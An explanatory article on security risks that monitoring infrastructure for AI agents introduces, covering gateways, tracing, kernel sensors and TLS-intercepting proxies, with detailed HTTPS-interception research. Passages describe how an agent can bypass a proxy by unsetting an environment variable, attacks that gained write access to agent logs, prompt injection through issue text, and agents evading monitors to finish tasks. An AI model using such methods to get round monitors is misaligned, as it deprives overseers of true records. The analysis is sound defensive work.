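# How monitoring infrastructure for AI agents can add security vulnerabilities

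## How AI agents are monitored and what it means to trust the monitor

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out with a tool such as a shell, a browser or a web API, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. Companies use agents to write software, handle email and operate other systems, often for hours with nobody watching. The person or organisation responsible for an agent, its overseer, therefore usually adds a monitor, which is any component that observes, records or blocks what the agent does. But monitors are software that can also be attacked. They read confidential traffic and some hold passwords, so an attacker who takes over a monitor gains its access and permissions. The same problem arose in web security in the 2010s, when antivirus programs and corporate firewalls decrypted HTTPS traffic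 to inspect it and often made the connections less secure.

### One tool call, from model to server

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a customer reported as issue 412 of a software project. The agent program keeps a list of messages, which starts with the system prompt (standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools) and the developer's request. The program sends this list to the model, usually over the internet to the company that hosts it. The model replies with a request, written in a fixed format, to run a command with the shell tool. The command uses curl, a program for fetching data over the web, to download issue 412 from the code-hosting service.

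At this point the model has only produced a string and has not accessed the network. The agent program parses the string and starts a shell, which starts curl. Curl opens an encrypted connection to the code host, presents the project's access token and receives the text of the issue. The program appends that text to the list and sends the whole list to the model again. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a sixteen-line algorithm that stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

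An overseer can put a monitor at several places on this route, and each gives a different view. One possible place is a gateway, a service between the agent program and the model that routes, logs and authorises requests. A gateway can log the prompt, the command that the model proposed and, one round later, the issue text as the program reported it, but curl's own connection does not pass through it. If the command also sent a copy of the source code somewhere and printed nothing about it, the gateway would have a record of the command but not of the data that left the machine.

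The model provider can keep much the same record as the gateway, because it needs the prompt in readable form to run the model. The provider stores these logs on its own machines under its own retention rules, so the overseer sees only what the provider chooses to share. If the agent program misreports a result, the provider's logs and the gateway's will both contain the same error.

Tracing code runs inside the agent program and records every prompt, tool call, tool result and output in a stored record, called a trace, before anything is encrypted. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the harness (the program around the model) as a natural control point for logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. But tracing code runs with the same privileges as the program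 it records, so anything that can change one can often change the other.

A sensor in the operating system can record what an agent does without relying on the agent program's own reports. On Linux it typically uses eBPF, which lets small programs run safely inside the kernel and report each time a process starts, opens a file or makes a connection. Such a sensor would record the shell starting curl and curl connecting to an address. It would mostly not capture the content, because curl encrypts the data before handing it to the kernel. Pirch and colleagues built an eBPF monitor to judge whether their attacks on four agents had worked, and found that a monitor attached to one process can miss that process's children. Commands in Docker containers were even harder to catch because they run under a different parent process. The team had to hook every process-forking call and all Docker commands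 on the machine.

Finally, all of the agent's outbound traffic must pass through the egress proxy. Without decrypting the traffic, the proxy can usually identify which server curl is connecting to and measure how much data goes each way, so it can block every destination except the code host. But it has to decrypt and read the traffic to distinguish a download of issue 412 from an upload of the customer database to a public project on the same host.

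One product can occupy several of these positions. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around the open-source agent OpenClaw, has a gateway that filters both network connections and requests to the model.

### How a proxy reads an encrypted connection

HTTPS is the web protocol HTTP carried over TLS, which encrypts the connection and authenticates the server. Whether someone can intercept the connection depends on the authentication, because encryption does not protect a message sent to an impostor.

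The server proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA). *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes certificates as establishing an identity chain verified by a trusted third party. The client, here curl, checks the certificate against its root store, the list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. This list normally comes with the operating system or browser, and updates occasionally change it.

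*A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) describes the handshake that opens a TLS connection. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the client sends the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, its half of a key exchange and, normally, the name of the server it wants. The server replies with its own half and its certificate chain, and signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys. The client follows the signatures up the chain until it reaches a root certificate in its store, then checks that the name is right and that no certificate in the chain has expired or been revoked. Some browsers also require proof that the certificate appears in public logs, and a client can insist on one particular key, which is called pinning.

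Without pinning, these checks don't tie a domain to a particular authority, so any CA in the root store can ordinarily issue a certificate for any domain. Whoever adds a CA to the store can therefore impersonate any server to that client. TLS interception relies on this.

1. An administrator creates a private CA for the proxy and installs its root certificate on the machine where the agent runs.
2. Curl tries to reach the code host. Network settings direct the connection to the proxy, which plays the part of the server.
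3. The proxy opens a second TLS connection, to the real code host. Here it plays the client, and it is the proxy that has to check the host's certificate.
4. The proxy generates a new certificate with the code host's name and a public key of its own, signs it with the private CA and presents it to curl. Curl finds that CA in its root store and accepts.
5. Curl encrypts its request, access token included, with keys that it shares with the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, inspects it, and encrypts it again with the keys that it shares with the code host. The reply comes back the same way.

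*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) depicts HTTPS interception as two TLS connections with plaintext HTTP between them. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) describes the same process as decrypting, inspecting and re-encrypting traffic. CISA's alert calls the technique a man-in-the-middle attack, but de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot consider that label abusive when the network's owner installed the proxy. The disagreement is about consent, since the proxy and the attack work the same way.

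Curl cannot see the server's real certificate, so it cannot check whether the certificate has been revoked or compare its key with a pinned one. It also cannot tell whether the proxy's connection to the server uses an obsolete cipher. It relies on the proxy for all of these checks, and de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot report that intercepting middleboxes have in practice skipped critical steps. They also discuss a draft TLS extension in which the proxy would forward the server's certificate for the client to judge. The client would still have to trust the proxy, because no cryptography binds the forwarded certificate to the connection that the proxy actually made.

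A monitor can also read the traffic while leaving the single connection intact. Some clients can write the secrets of each session to a file, and a monitor with access to the file can decrypt a recording. With older versions of TLS, a copy of the server's private key could be enough, but TLS 1.3 removed the key exchange that made this possible. Using session keys requires moving them from the client to the monitor, and the system that moves them needs protection too.

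### Attack surface

An intercepting proxy adds to a system's attack surface, the total set of places where an attacker can get at the system. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) observe that many attacks either send data into a system or take data out of it, so they look for the ways data can cross the system's boundary. Entry points are the methods (functions in the system's code) that receive data from outside, and exit points are the methods that send data out. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, over which an attacker reaches the system. Untrusted data items are files, database records and other lasting objects that the system shares with its surroundings, so an attacker can write to a file that the system reads later.

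*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) combines these into a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data items. It weights each element by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of getting the access rights to use it. The measurement consists of three totals, one for each set. A function counts for more if it runs with administrator rights, and a port counts for more if it is open to anyone than if it requires a login.

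These definitions are broad. A method that makes a call and only receives an answer is still an entry point, and a method that writes a log file is an exit point. The entry and exit points of the proxy in the example therefore include the code that parses curl's requests, the code that parses the code host's responses, the function that reads the configuration file, the administration interface and the log writer. The numerator of that ratio is large because every web server the agent visits can send input to the proxy, which holds the decrypted traffic of every other agent behind it.

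According to Manadhata and Wing, a large attack surface means that an attacker will probably exploit a system's existing vulnerabilities with less effort and to greater effect. It does not imply that the system has many vulnerabilities. They also restrict the comparison to similar systems, and an agent with a proxy is only roughly similar to the same agent without one, because the proxy also removes some exposure. For example, if the proxy blocks everything except the code host, other servers on the internet can no longer send input to curl.

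### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The harm from a successful attack on a component depends on what relies on that component. The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce its security policy. If something in the TCB goes wrong, the policy may fail. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) contrasts the TCB with the much larger part of a system that "can misbehave without affecting security". In its example, a client fetches a signed message from an untrusted disk over an untrusted network and can still be sure who signed it, because the client checks the signature itself. The disk and the network are outside the TCB, while the checking code and the keys are inside. Settings matter as much as code, because a proxy with no bugs will still enforce a wrong rule if an administrator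 enters one.

Lampson and colleagues add that components outside the TCB should be "fail-secure", meaning that when one breaks, the system may refuse access it should have granted but must not grant access it should have refused. They explicitly leave availability out of the paper. An analysis of monitors has to include it, because the untrusted disk can lose the message even though it cannot forge it. A component can therefore be outside the TCB for one property and inside it for another, so any reference to "the TCB" needs to specify the property.

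The same reasoning applies to the network when the connection uses TLS. The routers between curl and the code host carry only ciphertext, so a hostile router can cut the connection but cannot read the request or alter it unnoticed. An intercepting proxy sits on the same path, but it is inside the TCB because curl trusts its root certificate, which lets it read and alter the request.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set requirements that security engineers still use for components that control access rather than only watch. It introduced the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The study requires the monitor to be tamperproof, because tampering would invalidate its checks. It must always be invoked, because any programs that run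 with the checks off become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough that people can analyze and test it completely, and be sure they have done so, because they have no basis for certifying the system unless they can establish that the monitor works in all cases.

The study tests the Honeywell 635, a computer of the period, against this standard. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system ran with that check suspended while it did input and output on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as the reference monitor instead, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

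Agent monitors face the same difficulties. Many command-line programs get their proxy's address from an environment variable, which an agent with a shell can unset in one line, so a proxy is "always invoked" only if a firewall blocks all traffic that bypasses it. Pirch and colleagues tested for tampering by checking whether someone who could only exchange messages with an agent could gain write access to its log files. The attack worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed on Nanobot. IronClaw is a rewrite whose stated purpose is security, so the result is hard to attribute to neglect of security.

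The size requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines, but Pirch and colleagues point out that moving functions out of the core helps only if the separated parts have fewer privileges. Otherwise, the complexity has moved but has as much authority as before. Penetration testing can't establish that a system is secure either. Anderson argued, of the teams that tried to break into Air Force systems, that when such a team fails, the system's security is unknown.

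### When a monitor joins the TCB

A monitor is in the trusted computing base (TCB) for a security property if that property can fail when an attacker fully controls the monitor and everything else works correctly. For example, the property might be that nobody but the developer's company and the code host can read the access token.

The table applies the test to a passive copy of traffic, an inline proxy that can block, and a proxy that also holds keys. Confidentiality here means that outsiders cannot read the content of the agent's traffic. Integrity means that requests and replies arrive as their senders wrote them, and availability means that the agent can reach the servers it needs.

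| Monitor | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copy of ciphertext | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Passive copy plus session keys | Inside | Outside, unless the keys leak to someone on the path | Outside |
| Inline proxy that blocks by server name | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Inline proxy that decrypts | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Decrypting proxy that also holds credentials | Inside, for stored keys as well as traffic | Inside, including requests the agent never made | Inside |

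A network switch that mirrors encrypted packets to a recorder requires very little additional trust, but for most purposes it also provides very little insight. The recorder can leak server names and traffic volumes, but not content. If it also receives session keys, an attacker who breaks into it can read everything it stored. In modern TLS, the keys that encrypt the data also authenticate it, so an attacker who obtained them while the session was still open, and who was on the network path, could also change the traffic. The recorder alone could not do this because it cannot write to the connection.

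An agent's availability depends on an inline proxy whether or not the proxy decrypts traffic. The proxy's designers must choose whether a crash stops all traffic, which also stops the agent, or lets traffic through unobserved, in which case the monitor no longer meets Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked. If the proxy decrypts traffic, the other two properties also depend on it, because it can give curl a false version of issue 412 or send the code host a request that curl never made.

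In a design known as credential injection, the agent sends its request without the real access token and the proxy adds it. An attacker who compromises the proxy can steal the token and act as the agent from anywhere until someone revokes it, not only while a connection is open. But this design also removes the agent program, the shell and every package the agent installs from the TCB for the token's secrecy, because none of them ever holds the token. This may well be a good tradeoff for an agent that runs untrusted code, although it puts the tokens of many agents in one place.

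All of these monitors are also in the trusted computing base (TCB) for the property the overseer installed them to provide, a complete and true record. An attacker who controls the recorder can always falsify what the overseer sees, even if the agent's traffic is perfectly safe.

### What each addition costs

When a property needs every component in its TCB to work, adding components, each of which could fail, makes the property more likely to fail. Suppose the secrecy of the access token depends on the agent program, the operating system and curl, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all three work is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%, so the property has a 2.97% chance of failing. If the overseer adds a decrypting proxy with a 2% chance of failure and a logging library with a 1% chance, the chance that all five work drops to 94.14%. The property's chance of failing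 rises to 5.86%, nearly double.

For any number of components in the TCB, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of component i and Π is the product over all of them. The percentages in the example are invented, but the same pattern holds for real ones. When the probabilities are small, the result is close to their sum, so each component that joins the TCB adds roughly its own chance of failure. A component outside the TCB for the property is not included in the product, so it matters which cell of the table a monitor falls in.

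The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they often are not. The proxy and the agent program may use the same TLS library, or one administrator's password may open both. If the individual probabilities stay fixed, shared causes lower the probability that the property fails, because more of the failures coincide. In the example, that probability ranges from 2%, the figure for the weakest component, if the failures overlap as much as possible, to 6% if no two coincide. Shared causes are harmful when two monitors are meant to back each other up. If each misses 10% of attacks, both would miss 1% of attacks if their failures were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones.

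A worse problem is that the pᵢ can change. A compromised proxy can send hostile replies to the agent program, whose 1% estimate assumed no such proxy. Attackers also have more reason to target a proxy that serves a thousand agents than any one of those agents. But a proxy that blocks most destinations may make the agent program less likely to fail, and a sum that only adds terms omits this benefit.

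### Who might attack the monitor

All these probabilities depend on who is attacking and from where. An outsider starts with no access, but can target an intercepting proxy by setting up a web server and waiting for an agent to visit, or by searching for an administration port or log store left open to the internet.

A dishonest supplier, or an intruder who has compromised an honest one, does not need to break into the customer's system, because the supplier's code already runs inside the trusted computing base (TCB) and changes with every update. Anderson noted in 1972 that a customer cannot guarantee that software maintained by its manufacturer contains no trap doors. The Frontier Model Forum lists compromise of the tool supply chain among the main ways to attack agents, and observes that a compromised tool both runs malicious code and puts text directly in front of the model. A gateway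 that passes on the model's replies is in at least as good a position to attack the agent.

An attacker can also use the agent itself through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Issue 412 could contain such instructions, because on a public project anyone with an account could write it, and its text goes into the same list of messages as the developer's request. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four agents they studied. When they repeated their attacks on IronClaw with two other models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, the models carried out most of them, though some prompts needed rewording. This exposes the monitor to an outsider who can run shell commands inside the network, reach administration ports closed to the internet, and send the proxy any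 malformed request.

Finally, the agent may act against its overseer's wishes without an attacker's involvement, because it misread an instruction or because bypassing the monitor was a way to finish the task. The closest earlier model is Anderson's "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. Filtering incoming text does not help in this case, and an investigator who searches the trace for a planted instruction will not find one. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a security framework designed both for this case and for agents steered by an attacker. It assumes that agents are capable of sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that every agent will eventually be induced to act maliciously. These are design assumptions rather than measured results, but they are sensible because both kinds of agent operate from the same position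 in the system with the same tools. The framework enforces its rules beneath the agent, in a layer that intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system. Its security argument assumes that this layer and the hardware under it have no vulnerabilities, although the paper concedes that no such software or hardware exists.

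## What studies of HTTPS interception found

In the mid-2010s, several teams tested decrypting proxies used in antivirus programs, parental controls and corporate firewalls. They found that most of the products connected to web servers less securely than a browser would have on its own. The largest study, by Durumeric and colleagues, also measured how often interception happened on the live web.

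### How a server can detect a proxy

An intercepting proxy looks like an ordinary client to a web server, but the server receives data from two different programs. The proxy usually passes on the browser's HTTP request, whose User-Agent header names the browser and operating system. The proxy itself produces the Client Hello, the opening message of the TLS handshake. This message lists the client's cipher suites (combinations of encryption algorithms) and optional extensions, and TLS libraries differ in what they list and in what order. If the header names Chrome but the Client Hello offers a feature that Chrome has never had, some other program made the connection.

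Durumeric and colleagues collected 874 handshake fingerprints from different versions of the main browsers and used them to write rules about what each browser could have sent. They used rules rather than exact matches because user settings and system updates change the lists a browser sends. A missing cipher is often not evidence of interception, since users can switch ciphers off, but an extra cipher or extension is much stronger evidence. For example, no major browser has ever supported the heartbeat extension, but 82% of the connections that the team classed as intercepted advertised it.

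The team also fingerprinted 104 security products and other programs to identify which one had made a given connection. Every fingerprint was unique except those of eight pieces of unwanted software built with the same toolkit.

The method can miss a proxy that copies the browser's handshake exactly. Such a proxy would tend to preserve the browser's security, so the measurements may undercount the better products. This bias is probably limited, because two of the best performers, from Avast and Blue Coat, copied the browser's ciphers and still left recognisable fingerprints.

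### How common interception was

The team applied its rules to 7.75 billion handshakes from three places on the internet, chosen because each sees a different population of users.

The first sample came from the server that Firefox contacts to check for updates, which received 4.36 billion connections over about two weeks in February 2016. The team could not read the User-Agent header, but almost nothing except Firefox connects to that server, so they counted any handshake that Firefox could not have produced as intercepted. They found that 4.0% of connections were intercepted. This is the cleanest of the three samples, though it covers only one browser. Firefox also keeps its own root store, so a product that adds its certificate only to the operating system's store cannot intercept Firefox's traffic.

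The second sample came from popular shopping sites, which loaded an invisible image from a server that recorded handshakes for two weeks in August and September 2015. In this sample, 6.2% of connections were intercepted, and another 0.9% probably were. The team lowered the interception rate from an initial 6.8% by excluding any fingerprint that appeared with fewer than 50 different User-Agent headers, since it could have come from an automated crawler imitating a browser.

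Crawlers were a much bigger problem in the third sample, a random 0.5% of connections to Cloudflare during one week in May 2016. Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites, so it attracts many scripts that try to copy those sites or guess passwords. A script that uses curl and claims to be Chrome produces the same mismatch as a proxy. Initially, 31% of connections appeared intercepted. After the team removed rare fingerprints and hosting companies, the rate still ranged from 11% in the Americas to 42% in Asia. The published figure of 10.9% covers only large US networks that mainly serve end users, and Durumeric and colleagues warn that abuse may still inflate it.

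"The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception" estimated that 5–10% of HTTPS connections overall were intercepted, more than ten times the rate earlier studies had found. Those studies used Flash, a browser plug-in, to inspect the certificates that reached users, and reported rates of 0.2% among visitors to Facebook and 0.4% among people shown an advertisement. The reason for the gap is not clear, but Facebook may have been blocked on many of the corporate networks that inspect traffic, and most phones could not run Flash.

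Most of the interception at the shopping sites came from software installed for protection. Where the team could identify the product, antivirus programs intercepted 58% of the connections, corporate proxies 35%, and malware 1%.

### How interception changed the connections

To measure the effect on security, Durumeric and colleagues graded each handshake by the weakest thing it would allow:

- **A**: as secure as a modern browser's connection.
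- **B**: less than ideal, for example because it lacks forward secrecy (the property that stealing a server's long-term key does not expose old recordings), but not open to any known attack.
- **C**: open to a known attack, or willing to use RC4, an old cipher with statistical flaws.
- **F**: so badly broken that an attacker on the network path could intercept and decrypt the session. Examples are a client that does not validate certificates and one that offers DES or "export-grade" ciphers, which have keys short enough to guess.

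They then compared the handshake's grade with the grade the browser named in the header would have earned. The last three columns of the table are percentages of the intercepted connections only.

| Traffic | Intercepted | Became weaker | Severely broken (F) | Became stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites, all | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
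| Shopping sites, through middleboxes | not given | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Cloudflare, US | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives different figures for the share of intercepted connections that became weaker: 97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare. The table's figures are more reliable because they match the totals from the paper's breakdown of every change from one grade to another.

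Multiplying the columns shows that interception weakened about 2.6% of all Firefox update connections, 1.6% of connections to the shopping sites and 4.9% of those in the Cloudflare sample. At the shopping sites, roughly 70% of intercepted connections kept the grade the browser would have had.

The Firefox result has little to do with corporate monitoring, although it looks the worst. Nearly half of the intercepted connections came from Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library, running with its default settings on Android phones. The team could not identify the app using it. The version on Android 4 offered export-grade ciphers and accounted for 21.6% of the intercepted connections, so the library probably produced more than half of the 36.8% graded F.

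The row for middleboxes is closer to the situation of a company that inspects its employees' traffic. It covers connections to the shopping sites in which the proxy had added its own header, as many corporate devices do. More than half of these connections were severely broken. The Firefox data supports this finding. Durumeric and colleagues examined the top 25 of the large networks with high interception rates and one dominant product. These were mostly financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions. Interception had weakened security at 24 of them, and at 12 the main product offered export-grade ciphers.

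Some connections became stronger because the browser behind the proxy was out of date. A proxy with a newer TLS library can protect an old copy of Internet Explorer from attacks that the browser itself would allow. The share of connections that became stronger was higher at Cloudflare (14.0%) than at the shopping sites (4.1%), largely because of timing. Browser makers still considered RC4 safe in August 2015, but Chrome and Firefox had dropped it by May 2016, and the team gave a C to any Cloudflare connection that offered it. Old browsers therefore started from a lower grade, which left more room for a proxy to improve on them. The same rule probably also raised the share that became weaker, since any proxy that still offered RC4 lowered a modern browser's grade from an A to a C.

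### What tests of the products found

Traffic recorded at a server includes only the client's side of the negotiation, so it does not show how a product handles a forged certificate. Durumeric and colleagues therefore installed the products between January and March 2016 and connected current browsers through them to a test site. The site presented certificates that a client should refuse, such as expired ones, self-signed ones and ones signed by authorities whose private keys were publicly known. It also recorded the ciphers each product offered and tried several known attacks.

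Eleven of the twelve corporate middleboxes weakened the connection in their default configuration, five of them severely. The exception was Blue Coat's ProxySG, which copied the browser's ciphers. Of the 20 client-side products, such as antivirus programs, 18 weakened the connection, ten of them severely. No product in either group made the connection more secure than a current browser would.

Grades varied even among products from the same company. Avast's antivirus program earned an A on Windows, while its Mac version offered the weak DES cipher and got an F. BullGuard's 2015 version got an F, and the next version got an A.

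An earlier study had looked more closely at software of this kind. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan (2016), in *Killed by Proxy*, started from 55 antivirus and parental-control programs for Windows. They found 14 that added a root certificate to the computer, 12 of which actually intercepted traffic, and tested them between March and August 2015. Four products let an attacker on the network impersonate any website as soon as they were installed, and two more did so once the user turned on filtering. (Some of these failures came from the products' root certificates, a problem best known from Superfish, an advertising program that shipped on Lenovo laptops.)

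Nine of the 12 proxies had flaws in how they checked certificates. Three parental-control programs, CYBERsitter, KinderGate and PC Pandora, accepted nearly every invalid certificate. All three still validated certificates incorrectly or not at all when Durumeric and colleagues tested them the next year. BullGuard's program compared the names in a certificate chain without verifying the signatures, so a forger only had to copy the name of a real authority.

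Other failures occurred only at certain times, so a quick test would miss them. The March 2015 version of Kaspersky's antivirus did not validate certificates for at least the first minute after Windows started. After its trial licence expired, it kept intercepting traffic and accepted every certificate. Kaspersky corrected this by August, but users with expired licences could not receive the update automatically. G DATA's program at first accepted all certificates on email connections. Its later version asked users to approve every certificate, including valid ones, though users usually have no way to judge them.

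Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, ran more detailed tests on corporate products. They argued that flaws in these products matter more because one appliance may serve thousands of people and handle an organisation's most sensitive data. Between July 2017 and March 2018, they placed 13 appliances, one at a time, between a test browser and a test server, kept the default settings, and tried 32 kinds of certificate checks.

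Four appliances did not validate certificates at all by default. In one of them, Comodo's firewall, validation did not work even after the researchers unticked the box for accepting all certificates. Eleven appliances accepted certificates signed with MD5, a hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. This may let them forge a certificate with a valid signature. Only three appliances checked whether a certificate had been revoked.

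Five products appear in both of the studies that covered corporate appliances, which gives some idea of how they changed. In early 2016, Cisco's appliance offered export-grade ciphers and Sophos's offered RC4. By the later tests, neither offered any weak ciphers, and Untangle had also dropped RC4. WebTitan's certificate validation was broken in the first study and absent in the second. Durumeric and colleagues reported that Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway did not validate certificates, but Waked and colleagues, who had installed several rounds of updates, found that it blocked most of the invalid ones. The updates or the way the teams set up their tests may explain the difference.

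### Why the connections became weaker

A proxy can preserve a browser's security only if it does everything the browser does to secure a connection, and browser makers have put far more work into TLS than most vendors of inspection products have. The studies found several ways in which these products failed to match browsers' security.

Many products used old components. Durumeric and colleagues found some that shipped with TLS libraries years out of date. Other vendors had introduced new errors by modifying a library or writing their own implementation of TLS. A product's list of trusted certificate authorities can also be out of date. According to de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, BullGuard's list seemed to date from May 2009. It still included DigiNotar, an authority that the major browsers had stopped trusting in 2011 after a security breach. Ordinary browser updates had made that correction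 years earlier, but they did not change the proxy's list.

Poor default settings caused further problems. Several vendors had adopted a TLS library almost unchanged, and its defaults allowed broken ciphers. Administrators could tighten the settings, but the products made this difficult. Cisco's appliance, for example, had them type the allowed ciphers into a text box with no documentation or list of options. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that such poor usability contributed to the bad configurations they had seen in live traffic.

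Missing certificate checks do the most damage because they remove authentication. An attacker who controls a router between a company's proxy and a bank can answer the proxy's connection with a self-signed certificate in the bank's name. A browser would display a warning and stop, but a proxy that does not validate certificates accepts the forgery. The proxy then creates its own certificate for the bank, which the browser accepts. The attacker can now read the customer's password, even though both connections use strong encryption.

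The replacement certificate can hide smaller problems in the same way. Waked and colleagues found four appliances that accepted a server certificate with a 512-bit RSA key, which an attacker can break with modest effort, and then gave the browser a certificate with a 2,048-bit key. Ten appliances used TLS 1.2 with the browser even when they had negotiated TLS 1.0 with the server. Net Nanny, a parental-control program in the earlier study, did the same, although it supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0 with the server. Users usually notice a weak connection through a browser warning, which these products suppressed.

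A proxy with none of these faults could still offer less protection than a browser, because browsers also enforce rules that are not part of the basic TLS handshake. They can remember that a site should only use HTTPS, require proof that a certificate appears in public logs, and consult the browser maker's list of revoked certificates. None of the products that Durumeric and colleagues tested supported any of these checks. The researchers did not include the checks in their grading, so even a product with an A probably reduced security compared with a recent version of Chrome or Firefox.

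The browser cannot easily make up for the omission, since it never sees the server's real certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari also skipped their checks for pinned keys when a certificate chain ended in a locally installed root. Their makers did this deliberately so that inspection would work. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that neither the browser nor the proxy was validating strictly, and that browser makers and standards bodies needed to decide which should be responsible. The proxy would have to pass on details of its connection to the server if the browser were responsible, and the common TLS libraries would have to include the extra checks if the proxy were.

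After the team reported the flaws in August 2016, some vendors, including Avast and Fortinet, released fixes that year. Many companies did not reply, and one refused to accept a report without a product serial number. Several said that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility and that they would not change their defaults. That position is hard to defend, because the severely broken middlebox connections in the live traffic came from devices that customers had already configured.

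The team also questioned whether antivirus programs should intercept HTTPS at all. Unlike a corporate middlebox, an antivirus program runs on the user's own computer and can already read files and the browser's memory, so it has other ways to look for malicious content. The risk to the computer also goes beyond weak encryption. In the eight months before the paper, researchers had disclosed ten vulnerabilities in Avast's software, including one that let an attacker run code on the computer with a specially made certificate.

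### The official guidance

On 16 March 2017, weeks after the study appeared, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, issued an alert, which CISA now publishes, warning that every system behind an interception product was potentially affected. US-CERT said that many products did not properly verify a server's certificate chain before forwarding the client's data, and seldom passed verification errors on to the client.

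The alert gave administrators a practical test using badssl.com, a website that hosts pages with deliberately faulty certificates. An administrator opens these pages on a computer with a direct internet connection and notes which ones the browser refuses, then opens them in the same browser from behind the inspection product. If a page that was refused before now loads, the product has accepted a certificate that the browser would have rejected. The test takes minutes and would have exposed the worst products in all three studies, but it cannot catch a fault that appears only during start-up or after a licence expires.

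The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed in 2019 with its own guidance, a short document on the risks and challenges of TLS inspection and how to mitigate them. CISA announced it on 19 November, and the NSA's list of publications shows a version dated 16 December, titled *Managing Risk From Transport Layer Security Inspection*. Both agencies treated inspection as a risk that an organisation could choose to accept. The advice in the 2017 alert was for organisations that had carried out a risk assessment and decided they needed inspection, and it included a recommendation that anyone still considering inspection weigh the pros and cons first.

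### How well the findings have aged

The laboratory results describe products from 2015 to early 2018, and the live traffic dates from 2015 and 2016. Durumeric and colleagues tested trial versions, which could differ from the versions customers bought, although none of the manufacturers they contacted said that they did. They could not obtain Zscaler's widely advertised cloud service, but judged from its traffic that it would have earned a grade of B at best.

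The studies also measured exposure to attack, but they provide little evidence of how often attackers exploited it. Most of the proxies in de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan's study would accept a website certificate signed with the proxy's own root. The researchers searched a July 2015 scan of the public internet for such certificates and found only one, on a Russian hosting site. But a scan of public servers would not reveal an attacker who showed a forged certificate only to selected victims.

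No repeat of the traffic measurement appears to have been published from 2023 to 2026, although Cloudflare released two tools for detecting interception in 2019, described in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*. Researchers still rely on the old figures. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), for example, cites the 2017 study for an interception rate of 4 to 10%. The paper presents an intercepting proxy that runs on the user's own computer and follows that study's recommendations on cipher suites and certificate validation, but it still lists the attack surface that the proxy adds.

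The findings about ciphers are probably the most outdated. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows only modern ciphers, so a proxy that negotiates it cannot fall back on RC4 or DES. But a proxy may still accept older versions, and a newer protocol does not help if the proxy fails to verify the server's identity.

Faults of that second kind have continued to appear. On 18 October 2024 the antivirus company Bitdefender (2024) disclosed that the HTTPS scanner in its Total Security product accepted some certificates that were not marked for use by web servers. In two more advisories that day, the company reported that the scanner also trusted certificates signed with the outdated hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, and certain self-signed certificates. Each flaw could let an attacker impersonate websites, and the company rated each 8.6 out of 10 for severity.

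A fourth Bitdefender advisory concerned certificates issued by someone without the authority to do so. Anyone who owns a website can get a valid certificate for it, so a client must reject other certificates signed with that one. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan tested for this check in 2015, and the Bitdefender product they examined passed.

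## Whether the HTTPS findings apply to proxies for AI agents

Companies that run AI agents now route their traffic through proxies that work much like the products Durumeric and colleagues tested. The case for expecting the same harm is an analogy that rests on three premises:

1. Interception moves the checking of the server's certificate from the client to the proxy.
2. Proxies check certificates worse than the clients they replace.
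3. The client cannot see the difference.

If all of these hold for agents, inspection weakens their connections without anyone noticing. But agents mostly connect through command-line tools such as curl and git, and through libraries called by programs they may have just written, rather than through a browser as a person would. The proxies used for agents are also up to ten years newer than those in the studies.

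### What the proxies decrypt

The first premise holds for any proxy that decrypts traffic, since only the proxy sees the server's certificate. The analogy doesn't cover tunneled connections, where the proxy passes the encrypted data along unread and the client checks the server itself.

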